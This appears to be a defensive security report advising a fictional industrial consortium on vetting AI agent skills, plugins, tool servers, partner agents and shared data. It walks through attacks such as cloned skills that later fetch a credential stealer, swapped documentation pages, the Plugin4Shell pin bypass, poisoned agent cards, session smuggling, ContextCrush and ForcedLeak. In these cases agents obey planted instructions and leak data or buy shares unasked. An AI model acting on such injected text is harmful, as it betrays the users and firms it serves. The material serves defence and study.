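An approved package can change when its publisher releases a new version under the same name. Red Hat (2026) describes this problem for Claude Code plugins, which bundle skills, commands and connections to tools. Unless a plugin is pinned to a specific version, a user who reinstalls it gets whatever is then on the repository's main branch, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

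Tool descriptions can change without any new installation, because a tool server sends them while the agent is running. The price-comparison company could show reviewers one description in March and send agents another in June. Locally installed tool servers can change almost as easily. The security vendor Noma found that a server set to the "latest" version downloads new packages every time an agent loads it, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Noma considers skills more resistant to such changes, since most are static files that somebody has to update by hand.

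A dependency can change while the component's own files stay the same. If the part-number script asks for the newest release of a spreadsheet library, the library's maintainer decides what runs on the pump maker's machine. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) observes that coding agents also install libraries without a person approving each step. CopilotKit's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* describes a campaign that spread through more than 170 packages in the public JavaScript and Python registries and hit several AI companies, including Mistral AI.

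Finally, a component can tell the agent to read a web page, and the owner of that page can rewrite it at any time. Noma's argument about static files doesn't help here, because the page can change while the skill stays the same.

| What changes | Who can change it | Does the hash of the approved package reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The package | Its publisher, or an intruder with the publisher's account | Yes |
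| A tool description from a remote server | The company that runs the server | No, because members hold no package |
| A dependency | The library's maintainer | Only if the package includes the library |
| Remote content | Whoever owns the page | No |

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

The credential-stealing campaign of July 2026 relied on a change made after publication. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the primary report, reconstructs the campaign day by day. On 2 July an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. Three days later skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, began to show installations of the copied skills. At that point the skill files were identical to the genuine ones, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject them.

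On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run the program that stole the credentials. The main file of each skill still described an ordinary task, and an agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills also contained references to other skills in the family, so a skill with no malicious command could still lead an agent to the guide.

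Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Users still have to delete installed copies themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installations for the whole family. Vercel counts installations rather than people, and Zenity does not know how many victims there were. The total is also a poor measure of how many users installed a clean skill that later turned malicious. On 11 July the registry showed 46,600 installations across six of the skills, less than 3% of the final figure, so most of the recorded installations came after the change. A firm that first installed a skill on 20 July and pinned it would have pinned the malicious version. The clean period mainly helped the attacker build a reputation, and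 the skills were already on the registry's trending list on the day of the change.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Outside scanners and researchers exposed one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills remained malicious for about 22 days.

### AIR's test skill

The security company AIR showed that a skill's effect can change even when its files do not. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the experiment through AIR's report of 22 June and the records it left on GitHub. AIR wrote a skill that builds web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The instructions told the agent to consult the tool's online documentation, install whatever it required and handle the setup without troubling the user. Hoppe points out that an honest developer could have written the same instructions for a new and fast-changing tool. The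 only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR instead of Google.

AIR got a skill accepted into a marketplace repository that about 36,000 GitHub users had starred, and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill linked to a page that at first held the genuine documentation, according to *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, a German blog post. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR could have used the new page to instruct agents to run any program, but used it only to collect users' email addresses. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh had rated the skill safe. They had examined the submitted files, which contained no malicious code before or after the swap.

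AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that count. The attack's mechanism is better documented than its reach. Hoppe found the file still in the marketplace repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

Criminals have used the same method. Snyk, another security vendor, analysed a ClawHub skill that sent users to a public text-hosting page, where the attacker could replace the malicious commands without changing the link. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. These add-ons are exposed, but most of them may be harmless.

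### Plugin4Shell and the unverified pin

Pinning is the standard protection against a changed package. Git, the software that manages most source repositories, identifies each saved version by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can review one version and pin it by listing its hash, and the agent should then load only that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not guarantee this.

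The flaw came from ambiguous names. Git lets a repository's owner attach a name, called a branch, to a line of versions. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that someone who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch with the same name as the pinned hash. When the agent asked for the hash, Git could supply the attacker's branch instead, and the agent never checked which version it had received. Gemini CLI had a different naming ambiguity with the same result.

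An attacker first needs control of the repository. AIR argues that this is realistic, because it counted 925 skills in active use whose maintainers had lost control of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. The victim does not have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes how they repeat the flawed step whenever the marketplace pins a newer version. The malicious code could therefore arrive just as the marketplace records a properly reviewed update.

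AIR told the four vendors in June. The table shows their responses, with the public evidence that Digital Matters found on 27 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes a check of pinned plugin versions |
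| GitHub Copilot | No fix | No relevant entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it | Google moved consumer users to another agent in June |

GitHub replied that its site blocks branch names that imitate hashes. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which allow such names. A Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub is therefore protected against this trick, but could lose that protection if a plugin moved to another host.

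AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which seems overstated given the campaigns earlier in the year. It also says that customers of its own marketplace were safe, but that claim needs independent testing. The central finding has better support, because OpenAI's published change matches the flaw AIR described.

### Pins, mirrors and frozen instructions

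The consortium should still pin its components, but each member's software has to compare the hash of its installed files with the hash in the secretariat's signed approval. It should repeat this check at every start, because a background update or an intruder could alter the files after installation. A version label such as "v4" can't replace the hash, because the label's owner can move it to different code.

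The admission procedure already requires a complete package, and reviewers can check for missing libraries by installing it on a machine with no internet connection. The secretariat should also test the pin, since four large vendors overlooked the flaw in theirs. It could publish a harmless trial component, then supply a different version from the pinned one and confirm that all 25 members' agents refuse it.

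A mirror is a copy of the approved files on the secretariat's own server. Members install only from the mirror, so an attacker who takes over the publisher's repository cannot change what they install unless the secretariat accepts a new version. This would have blocked Plugin4Shell even in an agent without the fix, provided the attacker could not write to the mirror. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, similarly advises companies to route installations through an internal server or a list of approved items, and to switch off automatic updates where verification is incomplete.

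The mirror must not copy changes automatically. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or tool servers. Some public registries had copied documentation directly from these repositories, and so displayed the malicious download links on their own pages.

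Neither a pin nor a mirror would have stopped AIR's test skill, because its files never changed. The secretariat should therefore refuse any component that tells an agent to follow instructions from the internet. If a skill needs a design tool's documentation, the sponsor can submit a copy for reviewers to read and include in the package. For AIR's skill, the packaged copy would have been Google's genuine documentation, and AIR's later swap would have had no effect.

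Frozen documentation goes out of date, and a frozen skill may stop working when the tool changes. AIR's count of 17,800 add-ons also suggests that the rule would exclude many existing products unless someone repackaged them. The secretariat can do that work for 40 components. It cannot freeze data that has to be current, such as seal prices. For such data, the rule can only allow the agent to use the answer as data, and later defences have to handle any answer that still contains instructions.

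### Tool descriptions at each connection

Members cannot mirror a remote tool server, but they can detect some changes to it. At approval, the secretariat records the name, description and input format of each of the server's tools, puts these fields into a standard order and computes a hash for each tool. Whenever the pump maker's agent connects, the host computes the hashes again from the list it receives, before any of the text reaches the model. The host hides any tool whose hash does not match and sends the old and new descriptions to the secretariat. It also hides tools that were not on the approved list.

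Each member's host has to make this comparison itself, because a dishonest operator could recognise the secretariat's connection and send it the approved descriptions while sending different ones to the pump maker.

The comparison will sometimes block honest changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake, which would make a company that rewrites its descriptions every week tiresome to use. The consortium can deal with this by requiring companies, by contract, to give notice of changes. Like a signed tool definition, the comparison does not cover the server's code. To look for changes in the code, the secretariat could use an ordinary member's account to request prices that the secretariat already knows from the price tool at random times, and compare the answers. This would reveal a general change but probably not one aimed at a single firm or a single type of seal.

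### Reviewing the difference

Any change to an approved component should send it back to the reviewers. They can start with the changes between versions, which are usually much shorter than the package. In the skills.sh campaign, comparing versions on 11 July would have shown the same new file, with a command to download and run a program, in seven places. A reviewer who reads only the changes is more likely to notice that file than one who reads the whole repository.

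An attacker can respond by spreading a change over several harmless-looking updates. The secretariat should therefore repeat the full admission procedure whenever a component requests a new permission, contacts a new address or changes owner, and at least once a year.

The workload is manageable if updates come at a moderate pace. If each of the 40 components changes twice a month, reviewers have 80 updates to check each month. Testing each update once in a sandbox takes 200 minutes of machine time, at two and a half minutes per test. Reading the updates takes longer and would fill about half of one employee's working month at one hour per update. The secretariat can reduce this work by combining several small releases into one review, but then fixes arrive later.

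### When waiting is dangerous

A pinned component keeps its old flaws as well as its approved behaviour, and attackers can move quickly once they learn of a flaw. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that exploitation activity for a critical flaw in WordPress, the website software, began within hours of the patch. *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that details of two flaws in the programming language PHP leaked a day before the fix, and that one company saw attackers scanning for vulnerable servers 5.5 hours before the fix appeared. Both cases concern ordinary software on the public internet, which attackers can reach more easily than a skill on an office machine.

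In other cases, waiting a day before installing a new release would have been enough to avoid the malicious version. Wordfence (2026) says it detected a backdoored version of a WordPress plugin within two hours of its introduction, and researchers exposed the skills.sh attacker's PyPI packages about as fast. One project on GitHub uses both pinned hashes and a three-day wait before its automated updates.

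A rough calculation shows when to delay installing an update. Let m be the chance that the update is malicious, F the chance that someone exposes a malicious update within a waiting period of D days, v the chance that the update fixes an exploitable flaw, and e the chance per day that an attacker uses that flaw against a member. Waiting prevents a compromise with probability mF and permits one with probability of about veD. If both compromises would do equal damage, waiting reduces the expected damage when e is below mF / (vD).

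Suppose, using invented values, that one update in 1,000 is malicious, that outsiders expose 80% of malicious updates within three days, and that 5% of updates fix an exploitable flaw. The threshold is then 0.0008 / 0.15, or about 0.5% per day, which few flaws in a niche part-number skill are likely to reach. If the secretariat knows that the update fixes an exploitable flaw, v rises to 1 and the threshold falls to about 0.03% per day, so even a slight risk of exploitation justifies immediate action.

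The result depends heavily on F. Waiting helps only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime, as scanners do on PyPI. On skills.sh, nobody reported the malicious skills for three weeks, so a three-day delay alone would have achieved nothing. The consortium has to review new releases itself during the waiting period.

The secretariat also can't rely on publishers to announce every security fix. Claude Code 2.1.179 fixed Plugin4Shell, but Anthropic's release notes covered only connection problems, scrolling and loading speed. A firm that upgraded only for announced security fixes would have stayed exposed, while one that took every update after three days would have had the fix before the end of June. An update policy should set a deadline for installing each update as well as a minimum wait, and it should cover the agent software as well as the components.

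### An update rule for the consortium

Members switch off automatic updates for components and receive new versions only through the mirror, under one of two procedures. The time limits are suggestions.

| | Ordinary update | Urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The publisher releases a new version | Credible evidence of a flaw that attackers can exploit |
| Waiting period | At least three days | None |
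| Checks | Scanner, sandbox and a reader for every change | Scanner, a short sandbox run and a reader who confirms that the change repairs the flaw |
| Who decides | The named person at the secretariat, with three members' signatures for tools that handle money or confidential prices | The secretariat's duty officer and a reviewer from one member |
| Time limit | A decision within 30 days of release | Suspension within four hours if the risk is serious, and a decision on the fix within a day |
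| Afterwards | The approval lasts until the next change | The approval expires after seven days unless the ordinary procedure confirms it |

An attacker with a publisher's account might avoid the wait by labelling a malicious update as an urgent fix. The duty officer should confirm the flaw through a channel the attacker can't control from that account, such as a public vulnerability database or a telephone call to a known contact at the company. The officer should treat any pressure to skip this check as suspicious.

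The duty officer can also suspend the component while reviewers examine the fix. Suspension is often the best choice for a small consortium, because the pump maker can order seals by telephone for a day. It works less well for a tool that every order depends on, so members should agree in advance which components they can do without and for how long.

A member may suspend a component for its own agents immediately, without asking the secretariat. It may not install a new version before the other members do, because if that version were compromised, the firm could spread the compromise to them through the knowledge base.

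## Admitting agents run by other organisations

Pins and mirrors work for components that a member can copy. But the seal supplier's quoting agent runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change the agent's model, tools and instructions at any time. The pump maker therefore has to decide which outside agents its own agents may deal with, and on what terms, without being able to examine them.

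### One delegation, from card to result

Suppose the pump maker's ordering agent asks the supplier's quoting agent for 400 shaft seals. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides an exchange under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) into six stages. The table applies them to this order.

| Stage | What happens | What the pump maker can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The pump maker's host software fetches the supplier's agent card | The card's web address and, if the supplier signed the card, the signature | Whether the agent has the skills on the card |
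| Authentication | The host logs in by a method listed on the card | That it has reached the right address | The model, tools and instructions behind that address |
| Initiation | The ordering agent sends its request, and the quoting agent replies or opens a task | That the reply belongs to this request | What the supplier does with the data |
| Execution | The quoting agent works and sends updates | The status that the supplier reports | Which tools and other agents take part |
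| Interruption | The quoting agent pauses to ask for information or a new login | That the question arrived from the supplier | Whether it began there or with another company's agent |
| Termination | The task ends, and a result arrives if it succeeded | The result's format, and whether the price is plausible | How the agent arrived at the price and date |

The interruption stage can repeat any number of times. A supplier may need to know the shaft diameter before quoting, but each repetition gives a malicious agent another chance to influence the ordering agent.

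### Look-alike cards and false skills

An attacker first has to get its agent chosen. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026; not the Li group that studied agent skills) tested whether language models can tell a genuine agent card from imitations. Each test contained one genuine card and ten malicious variants with slightly different names or other details. The models failed to identify the genuine card in about 82% of trials on average. Random picking would fail 91% of the time (10/11), so the models did only a little better than chance.

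The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4, and newer ones may do better. But a consortium doesn't need a model to make this judgement, because ordinary software can compare a card's address and signing key with the list of members and reject all ten imitations.

The member list doesn't protect against a genuine member that advertises a skill its agent lacks. The publisher writes the skill names, descriptions and tags in an A2A card, and the protocol has no way to verify them. A supplier's agent could claim to check seals for use in food plants, collect customers' confidential drawings and return invented results. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party sign a statement about each sensitive skill, with an expiry date. Callers would take that party's key from their own settings, because an attacker could put a false key in the card. In the consortium, the secretariat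 could sign after testing the agent on several requests with known answers. The signature would show that the agent passed the test, but not that it will behave the same way later.

An agent may also have abilities that its card leaves out, which Li and colleagues call capability cloaking. They placed one such agent in each of three otherwise normal systems. None of the systems detected it, which is unsurprising because A2A hides an agent's tools from its callers. The agents also lowered scores on ordinary tasks, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

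### Instructions in a genuine card

The text of a card can carry an attack. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* demonstrates this with a simulated hotel booking. The host had fetched the cards of several agents. When a user asked for a room, the host gave its model the full text of every card, together with the user's request and payment details. The description on one card contained an instruction to the model, which then sent the booking data to the attacker's address before delegating the booking as usual. The user still got the expected service.

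Keysight, which sells a product that simulates this attack, does not report a success rate, and other models may resist the instruction. But the demonstration shows that an attacker can steal data without receiving a task, because the model reads every card before it chooses an agent.

A signature would not have prevented this, because a dishonest member, or an intruder in a member's signing system, can sign a harmful description too. The pump maker should therefore treat the text of every card as data, including cards from firms it trusts:

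- Ordinary software reads the address, login method and signature, and rejects a card with unexpected fields.
- The secretariat writes its own one-sentence description of each agent. The ordering agent's model sees this sentence instead of the card.
- The model chooses an agent by its number on the approved list, and the software looks up the address. The model can't supply an address of its own.
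- As with tool descriptions, the software checks the card's hash at each connection, and any change goes back to the secretariat for review.

This would be tedious for an open marketplace, but a consortium of 25 firms might have only about 50 agents to describe. If a member has to deal with an unlisted agent, it can give that agent's card to a separate model that has no tools or customer data and can only choose from fixed categories. An instruction hidden in the card could still make the model choose the wrong category, but it couldn't make the model send anything out.

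### Agent session smuggling

A malicious agent can adapt what it writes to each victim's replies, whereas a poisoned card contains the same text for every reader. In an attack that researchers at Palo Alto Networks call agent session smuggling, the malicious agent accepts a legitimate request, slips extra instructions into the exchange while the task is open, and then returns the expected answer. The user usually sees only that answer.

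They built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that delegated market research to a malicious research assistant. In the first, the research assistant asked harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its earlier conversation with the user, its standing instructions and the details of its tools. In the second, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. They assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, information the first attack could have revealed.

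Palo Alto Networks does not consider this a flaw in A2A, because any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation has the same weakness. The company had not seen the technique in real attacks and doesn't report how often its demonstrations succeeded.

Its main recommendation is that a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a fixed confirmation screen. It also recommends comparing each message from the remote agent with the user's original request and ending the session if the subject changes. This check might have stopped the share purchase. It would work less well in the parts trade, because the most damaging questions can be on topic, such as when the supplier's agent asks what other firms have quoted for the same seals.

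The pump maker can handle this better by limiting what its agent may disclose. A2A messages can carry structured data as well as text, so the host can fill in fixed fields such as part number, quantity and delivery date, and block free text from the model. The ordering agent then has no way to reveal a competitor's price. However, a buyer has to answer any question the fields don't cover.

### Six attacks on the official samples

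Li and colleagues ran all six attacks on systems built from the A2A project's official sample software. Each system had a host agent and three remote agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filter for messages to and from language models. The ranges cover travel, healthcare and finance.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success without filter | Success with filter |
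|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card spoofing | Publishes look-alike cards | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Hides some of its agent's abilities | 100% | Not tested |
| Cycle overflow | Gets agents to pass work around in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
| Half-open task flooding | Opens many tasks that wait for an answer, and never answers | 100% | 85–91% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Sends a link that makes the remote agent fetch its owner's internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
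| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document containing a script that a browser might run | 100% | 91–94% |

Such uniform results suggest that the samples had none of the relevant controls. The samples are demonstration software, and a company's production system may have protections that they do not. For script injection, the researchers counted a success when the marked document reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran the script, so that figure does not show how often scripts ran.

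The filter worked best against request forgery, probably because a link to an internal address looks suspicious by itself. It did little against task flooding, where each message may be harmless and only the number of open tasks reveals the attack. The consortium can stop flooding more reliably by limiting each partner's unanswered tasks, and circular work by limiting how many times agents may pass a task on. Li and colleagues recommend both limits but did not test them.

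The attacks also worked on the agent framework LangGraph, where all three that applied succeeded every time, and on the Agent Network Protocol, where the six tried succeeded in at least 98% of trials. Switching protocols would therefore not solve the problem.

### Eleven gaps in the specification

Some of these weaknesses come from the A2A specification itself. Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks that remain possible when every participant follows version 1.0.0 of the specification and switches on every optional protection.

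The researchers first used language models to turn the specification into 929 precise statements. Their software then combined the relevant ones into a finite-state machine, which maps the 37 conditions an exchange can be in and the 76 transitions between them, each triggered by an event. Finally, a language model searched the machine for paths that defeat one of A2A's security goals without breaking a rule.

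The search produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. One was a duplicate, and of the 15 distinct candidates left, they confirmed 11 (73.3%) and rejected four. The map was important, because when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, all nine attacks it proposed failed the same checks. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines the share of findings that are real with the share of real flaws found. With the first share at 73.3%, the second must be 100% to give that score, so the researchers seem to have counted only flaws their own search had produced, and A2A may have others.

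| Stage | Confirmed gaps |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody has to verify advertised skills; the rules leave open which signing keys to trust |
| Initiation | One client can join another client's conversation |
| Execution | Updates can continue after a client loses access; parts of a result lack an integrity check; simultaneous requests can interfere; nobody has to verify the address for notifications |
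| Interruption | A login request can widen an agent's authority; the original requester's identity gets lost; agents can wait for one another in a circle; paused tasks have no time limit |

The gap at the initiation stage could expose prices. A2A groups related tasks under a conversation identifier, and an agent may use earlier messages in the conversation to answer later ones. The specification ties each task to the client that created it, but doesn't tie the conversation to its creator. If a rival pump maker can log in to the quoting agent and knows the identifier, it can open a new task in the same conversation. The reply may then draw on the first pump maker's negotiations, and the rival's messages may distort later answers. The identifier is hard to obtain if the supplier generates long random ones, but A2A also lets servers accept identifiers that clients choose, which may be easier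 to guess. The supplier can close the gap by checking who created the conversation.

Losing the identity of the requesting agent matters when a task passes through several companies. Suppose the supplier's agent delegates transport to a haulier's agent, which asks for access to the pump maker's delivery calendar. The request travels back through the supplier, so the pump maker's employee sees only that the supplier's agent is requesting a login. If she provides one, a compromised supplier can keep it and use it later. The consortium should forbid members from passing credentials through a partner's agent, and the haulier should ask the pump maker directly.

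Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that the login standard OAuth already has the parts for a safer system. One extension can record the whole chain of delegation in a signed token. Others restrict a token to one recipient, or to a sender that holds a particular key, so a stolen copy is of little use. But these extensions are optional in agent protocols, so the pump maker can't assume that its partners use them. Card signing is optional too, and many of A2A's other protections are only recommendations. A consortium can make all of them compulsory in its own rules, although the 11 gaps would remain.

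Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues reported the shared-conversation and lost-identity gaps to A2A's maintainers, whose technical committee is working with them on changes, so a later version may close some of them. Members should record which version of A2A each partner's agent runs, and check what each new version changes before dropping any of their own precautions.

### Who vouches for a member

To check a signed card, the pump maker must know which keys belong to the other 24 firms. Consortium members can establish this in four main ways.

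Firms can exchange keys in pairs, under bilateral agreements, so that each decides for itself whom to trust. But 25 firms have 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 / 2), and to expel a dishonest member, the other 24 must each remove its key.

The firms in a consortium can instead appoint a certificate authority to sign every member's keys. *Federating Trust Perimeters*, Segat (2026), examines one standard of this kind, OpenID Federation, which lets two organisations verify each other without prior contact if both trust the same authority. Italy's digital identity wallet and Brazil's open banking scheme use it. Segat rejects it for his own purpose, which is to support unplanned dealings between organisations that have not joined a common scheme. His objection does not apply to a consortium, because its members have already joined one.

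Decentralised identifiers let an organisation create its own identity and publish the matching keys without asking an authority. The Agent Network Protocol's version keeps the keys on the organisation's website. Segat notes that it inherits the weaknesses of domain names and web certificates, so someone who takes over the site may be able to substitute new keys. An identifier shows only that its owner controls it, so someone still has to keep a list of the identifiers that belong to members.

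Segat's own proposal puts that list on a distributed ledger, a record that many parties share and can change only under agreed rules. The ledger would store the members' root keys and every decision to admit or remove a member, so no single firm could rewrite the list. He has not built the system, and he does not specify which ledger it would use or how members would reach agreement.

Two other proposals from 2026 combine parts of these approaches. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Global Agent Registry that acts as a certificate authority for individual agents. It signs an identity card that links each agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. A ledger is optional, whereas the same group's earlier system, BlockA2A, required a blockchain. The group dropped that requirement because of delays, transaction fees and the need for every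 participant to share a ledger.

An InterSAGE card also sets the most that an agent may ever do. When agents A and B meet, their permissions for the session are

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B),

where S_A and S_B are the limits on the two cards, S_policy is what B's owner allows A, and ∩ means "only what appears in both". A mistake in the owner's policy therefore can't give either agent more than its card permits. The formula suits permissions such as reading confidential prices, which both agents should hold before they exchange any. It suits delegation less well. The pump maker's agent contacts the supplier's because it cannot issue quotes itself, and read literally, the formula would remove that ability from the session.

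Zou and colleagues present a concept and leave proofs and performance tests to later papers. At least one detail needs repair, because the two agents calculate a shared secret by hashing two random numbers and two signatures, all of which they send to each other. Anyone who intercepts those messages can calculate the same secret unless the agents also use an encrypted channel.

The second proposal, *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), is an Internet-Draft dated 4 September 2026. It is one person's submission and is not a standard. Under it, each organisation keeps a registry of signed templates, each defining one agent. Another organisation may start one of these agents only if it has a signed grant.

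The table compares who decides on membership and what an attacker gains by taking over that party.

| Approach | Who can admit or expel | If an attacker takes over that party |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | Each firm, for itself | False partners can reach that firm's agents, but not other firms' |
| Consortium certificate authority | The secretariat | All 25 firms accept false members |
| InterSAGE | The Global Agent Registry | False agents pass every check; Zou and colleagues exclude theft of its root key from their protections |
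| Decentralised identifiers on websites | Nobody, unless the consortium adds a list | Whoever controls a firm's website can pose as that firm |
| Segat's ledger | As many members as the rules require | One member cannot change the list alone, but enough colluding members can |
| Trujillo's draft | The organisation that issues the grant | Outsiders can start that organisation's agents |

A certificate authority under joint control looks like the best choice for the consortium. The secretariat would maintain the list of members, but three of the five firms that hold the root key would have to sign each change, and a public log would record it. Members would get most of the benefits of a ledger, using arrangements they already need for approving tools. Each firm should still decide separately what each partner's agent may do for it, because membership alone is a poor reason to let an agent accept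 orders.

### Admission checklist and sample grant

The secretariat carries out the first six steps, and each member carries out the last two for itself.

1. Identify the company that operates the agent, a person who answers for it, and a telephone number for emergencies.
2. Confirm the company's signing key through a second channel, such as a call to a known contact.
3. Require a signed card, record its hash and write the description that other members' models will see.
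4. Ask which A2A version and model the agent uses, and which other companies' agents it passes work to.
5. Give the agent tasks with known answers.
6. Log in as a second test client and try to join the first client's conversation. Reject the agent if this succeeds.
7. Set limits on unanswered tasks, on the time a task may stay paused and on how often agents may pass it on.
8. Issue a grant. Without one, the member's software refuses the agent.

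Trujillo's draft is a useful starting point for the grant. Its grant format records the organisation that gives permission, the one that receives it, the permitted scopes and the lifetime. Software must refuse a grant with fields that the format doesn't define, and must reject two signatures on a document if both come from the same key. However, the draft covers starting another organisation's agent, whereas the pump maker sends tasks to an agent that the supplier already runs. The draft's grant also has no spending limit, so the fictional example below adds one, along with limits on data.

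```json
{
  "grant_id": "2026-0147",
  "grantor": "pump-maker.example",
  "grantee": "seal-supplier.example",
  "agent": "quoting-agent",
  "card_sha256": "4c1e...7da0",
  "allowed_tasks": ["quote_price", "confirm_date", "accept_order"],
  "max_order_eur": 5000,
  "max_month_eur": 20000,
  "data_allowed": ["part_number", "quantity", "delivery_date"],
  "may_pass_work_to": ["haulier.example"],
  "max_messages_per_task": 12,
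  "issued_at": "2026-10-12T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

The pump maker's host software enforces these limits, and its model cannot change them. If a seal costs €9, an order for 400 comes to €3,600 and goes through. An order for 4,000 comes to €36,000, and the host blocks it even if the quoting agent has persuaded the model to place it.

The host can't enforce the line about passing on work, because A2A hides the supplier's dealings with other agents, so the contract between the two firms has to include that line. The supplier also needs its own grant limiting what the pump maker's agent may ask of it.

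A malicious agent could split a large order into several small ones, each below €5,000. The monthly limit would cap the loss at €20,000 a month, or €60,000 by the time the grant expires if nobody notices. A firm that finds this too much can lower the limit or issue shorter grants, which it would have to renew more often.

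## Accepting shared data, memory and model updates

A grant limits what the supplier's quoting agent may do, but it cannot make the supplier's data accurate. An admitted partner can pass on a false delivery date, and an approved tool can return text that a stranger wrote. How long the harm lasts depends on where the data ends up.

| Route | How the data takes effect | How long the harm lasts | What removes the cause |
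|---|---|---|---|
| A document that an agent reads | The text enters the model's context for one task | Until the task ends, and again whenever an agent opens the document | Correcting or deleting the document |
| An entry in a knowledge base or an agent's memory | Software stores the text and retrieves it for later tasks | As long as the entry, or anything derived from it, remains | Deleting the entry and everything derived from it |
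| A training update | It changes the parameters of a shared model | Until the members replace the model | Restoring an earlier version or retraining |

An attack can move from one route to another. An agent that reads a poisoned document may save a summary of it, and a firm may later train a model on that summary.

### Documents from trusted services

A document can contain a prompt injection, and the model may use any of the agent's tools to follow it. The software discards the context when the task ends, but this doesn't undo any email or order the agent has already sent.

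Context7, a tool server run by Upstash, gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. It has had more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. A library's maintainers could attach their own instructions for AI assistants, and Context7 passed these on without filtering. The security vendor Noma found that an attacker could use this feature to control other people's assistants, a flaw known as ContextCrush. In Help Net Security's example, a developer asks for coding help and the assistant fetches documentation for a poisoned library. Hidden instructions then make the assistant copy local files to a GitHub page the attacker controls, while the developer sees only ordinary help.

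PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reports that Upstash has since added filters and that there were no confirmed attacks when the flaw became public. Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* gives it a medium score of 6.4 out of 10. The detailed rating lists no damage to Context7 itself but high damage to connected systems. The operator of a shared service may therefore have less reason than its users to want a quick fix.

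In ForcedLeak, Noma showed that an outsider could put instructions for an AI agent into a web form. Companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead forms to collect enquiries from possible customers, and each enquiry becomes a record in the company's customer database. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to process the enquiry containing the instructions, the agent looked up confidential records and sent them out inside the web address of an image. The address used a domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted sites, although its registration had expired.

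Noma reported the flaw in July 2025, and The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives its severity as 9.4. Salesforce recovered the domain and now blocks its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

Checking the identity of Context7 or Salesforce would not have stopped either attack, because the genuine service delivered the attacker's text. The consortium should rate a source by who can write to it rather than who runs it. If anyone can add a record to a member's customer database through a form, the consortium should trust that database no more than a public web page.

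People already plant such text where agents will read it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, cites a count by Riegler and Gautam of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. A members-only knowledge base should see fewer attempts, because a network built for agents is an unusually attractive target.

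### Entries that act later

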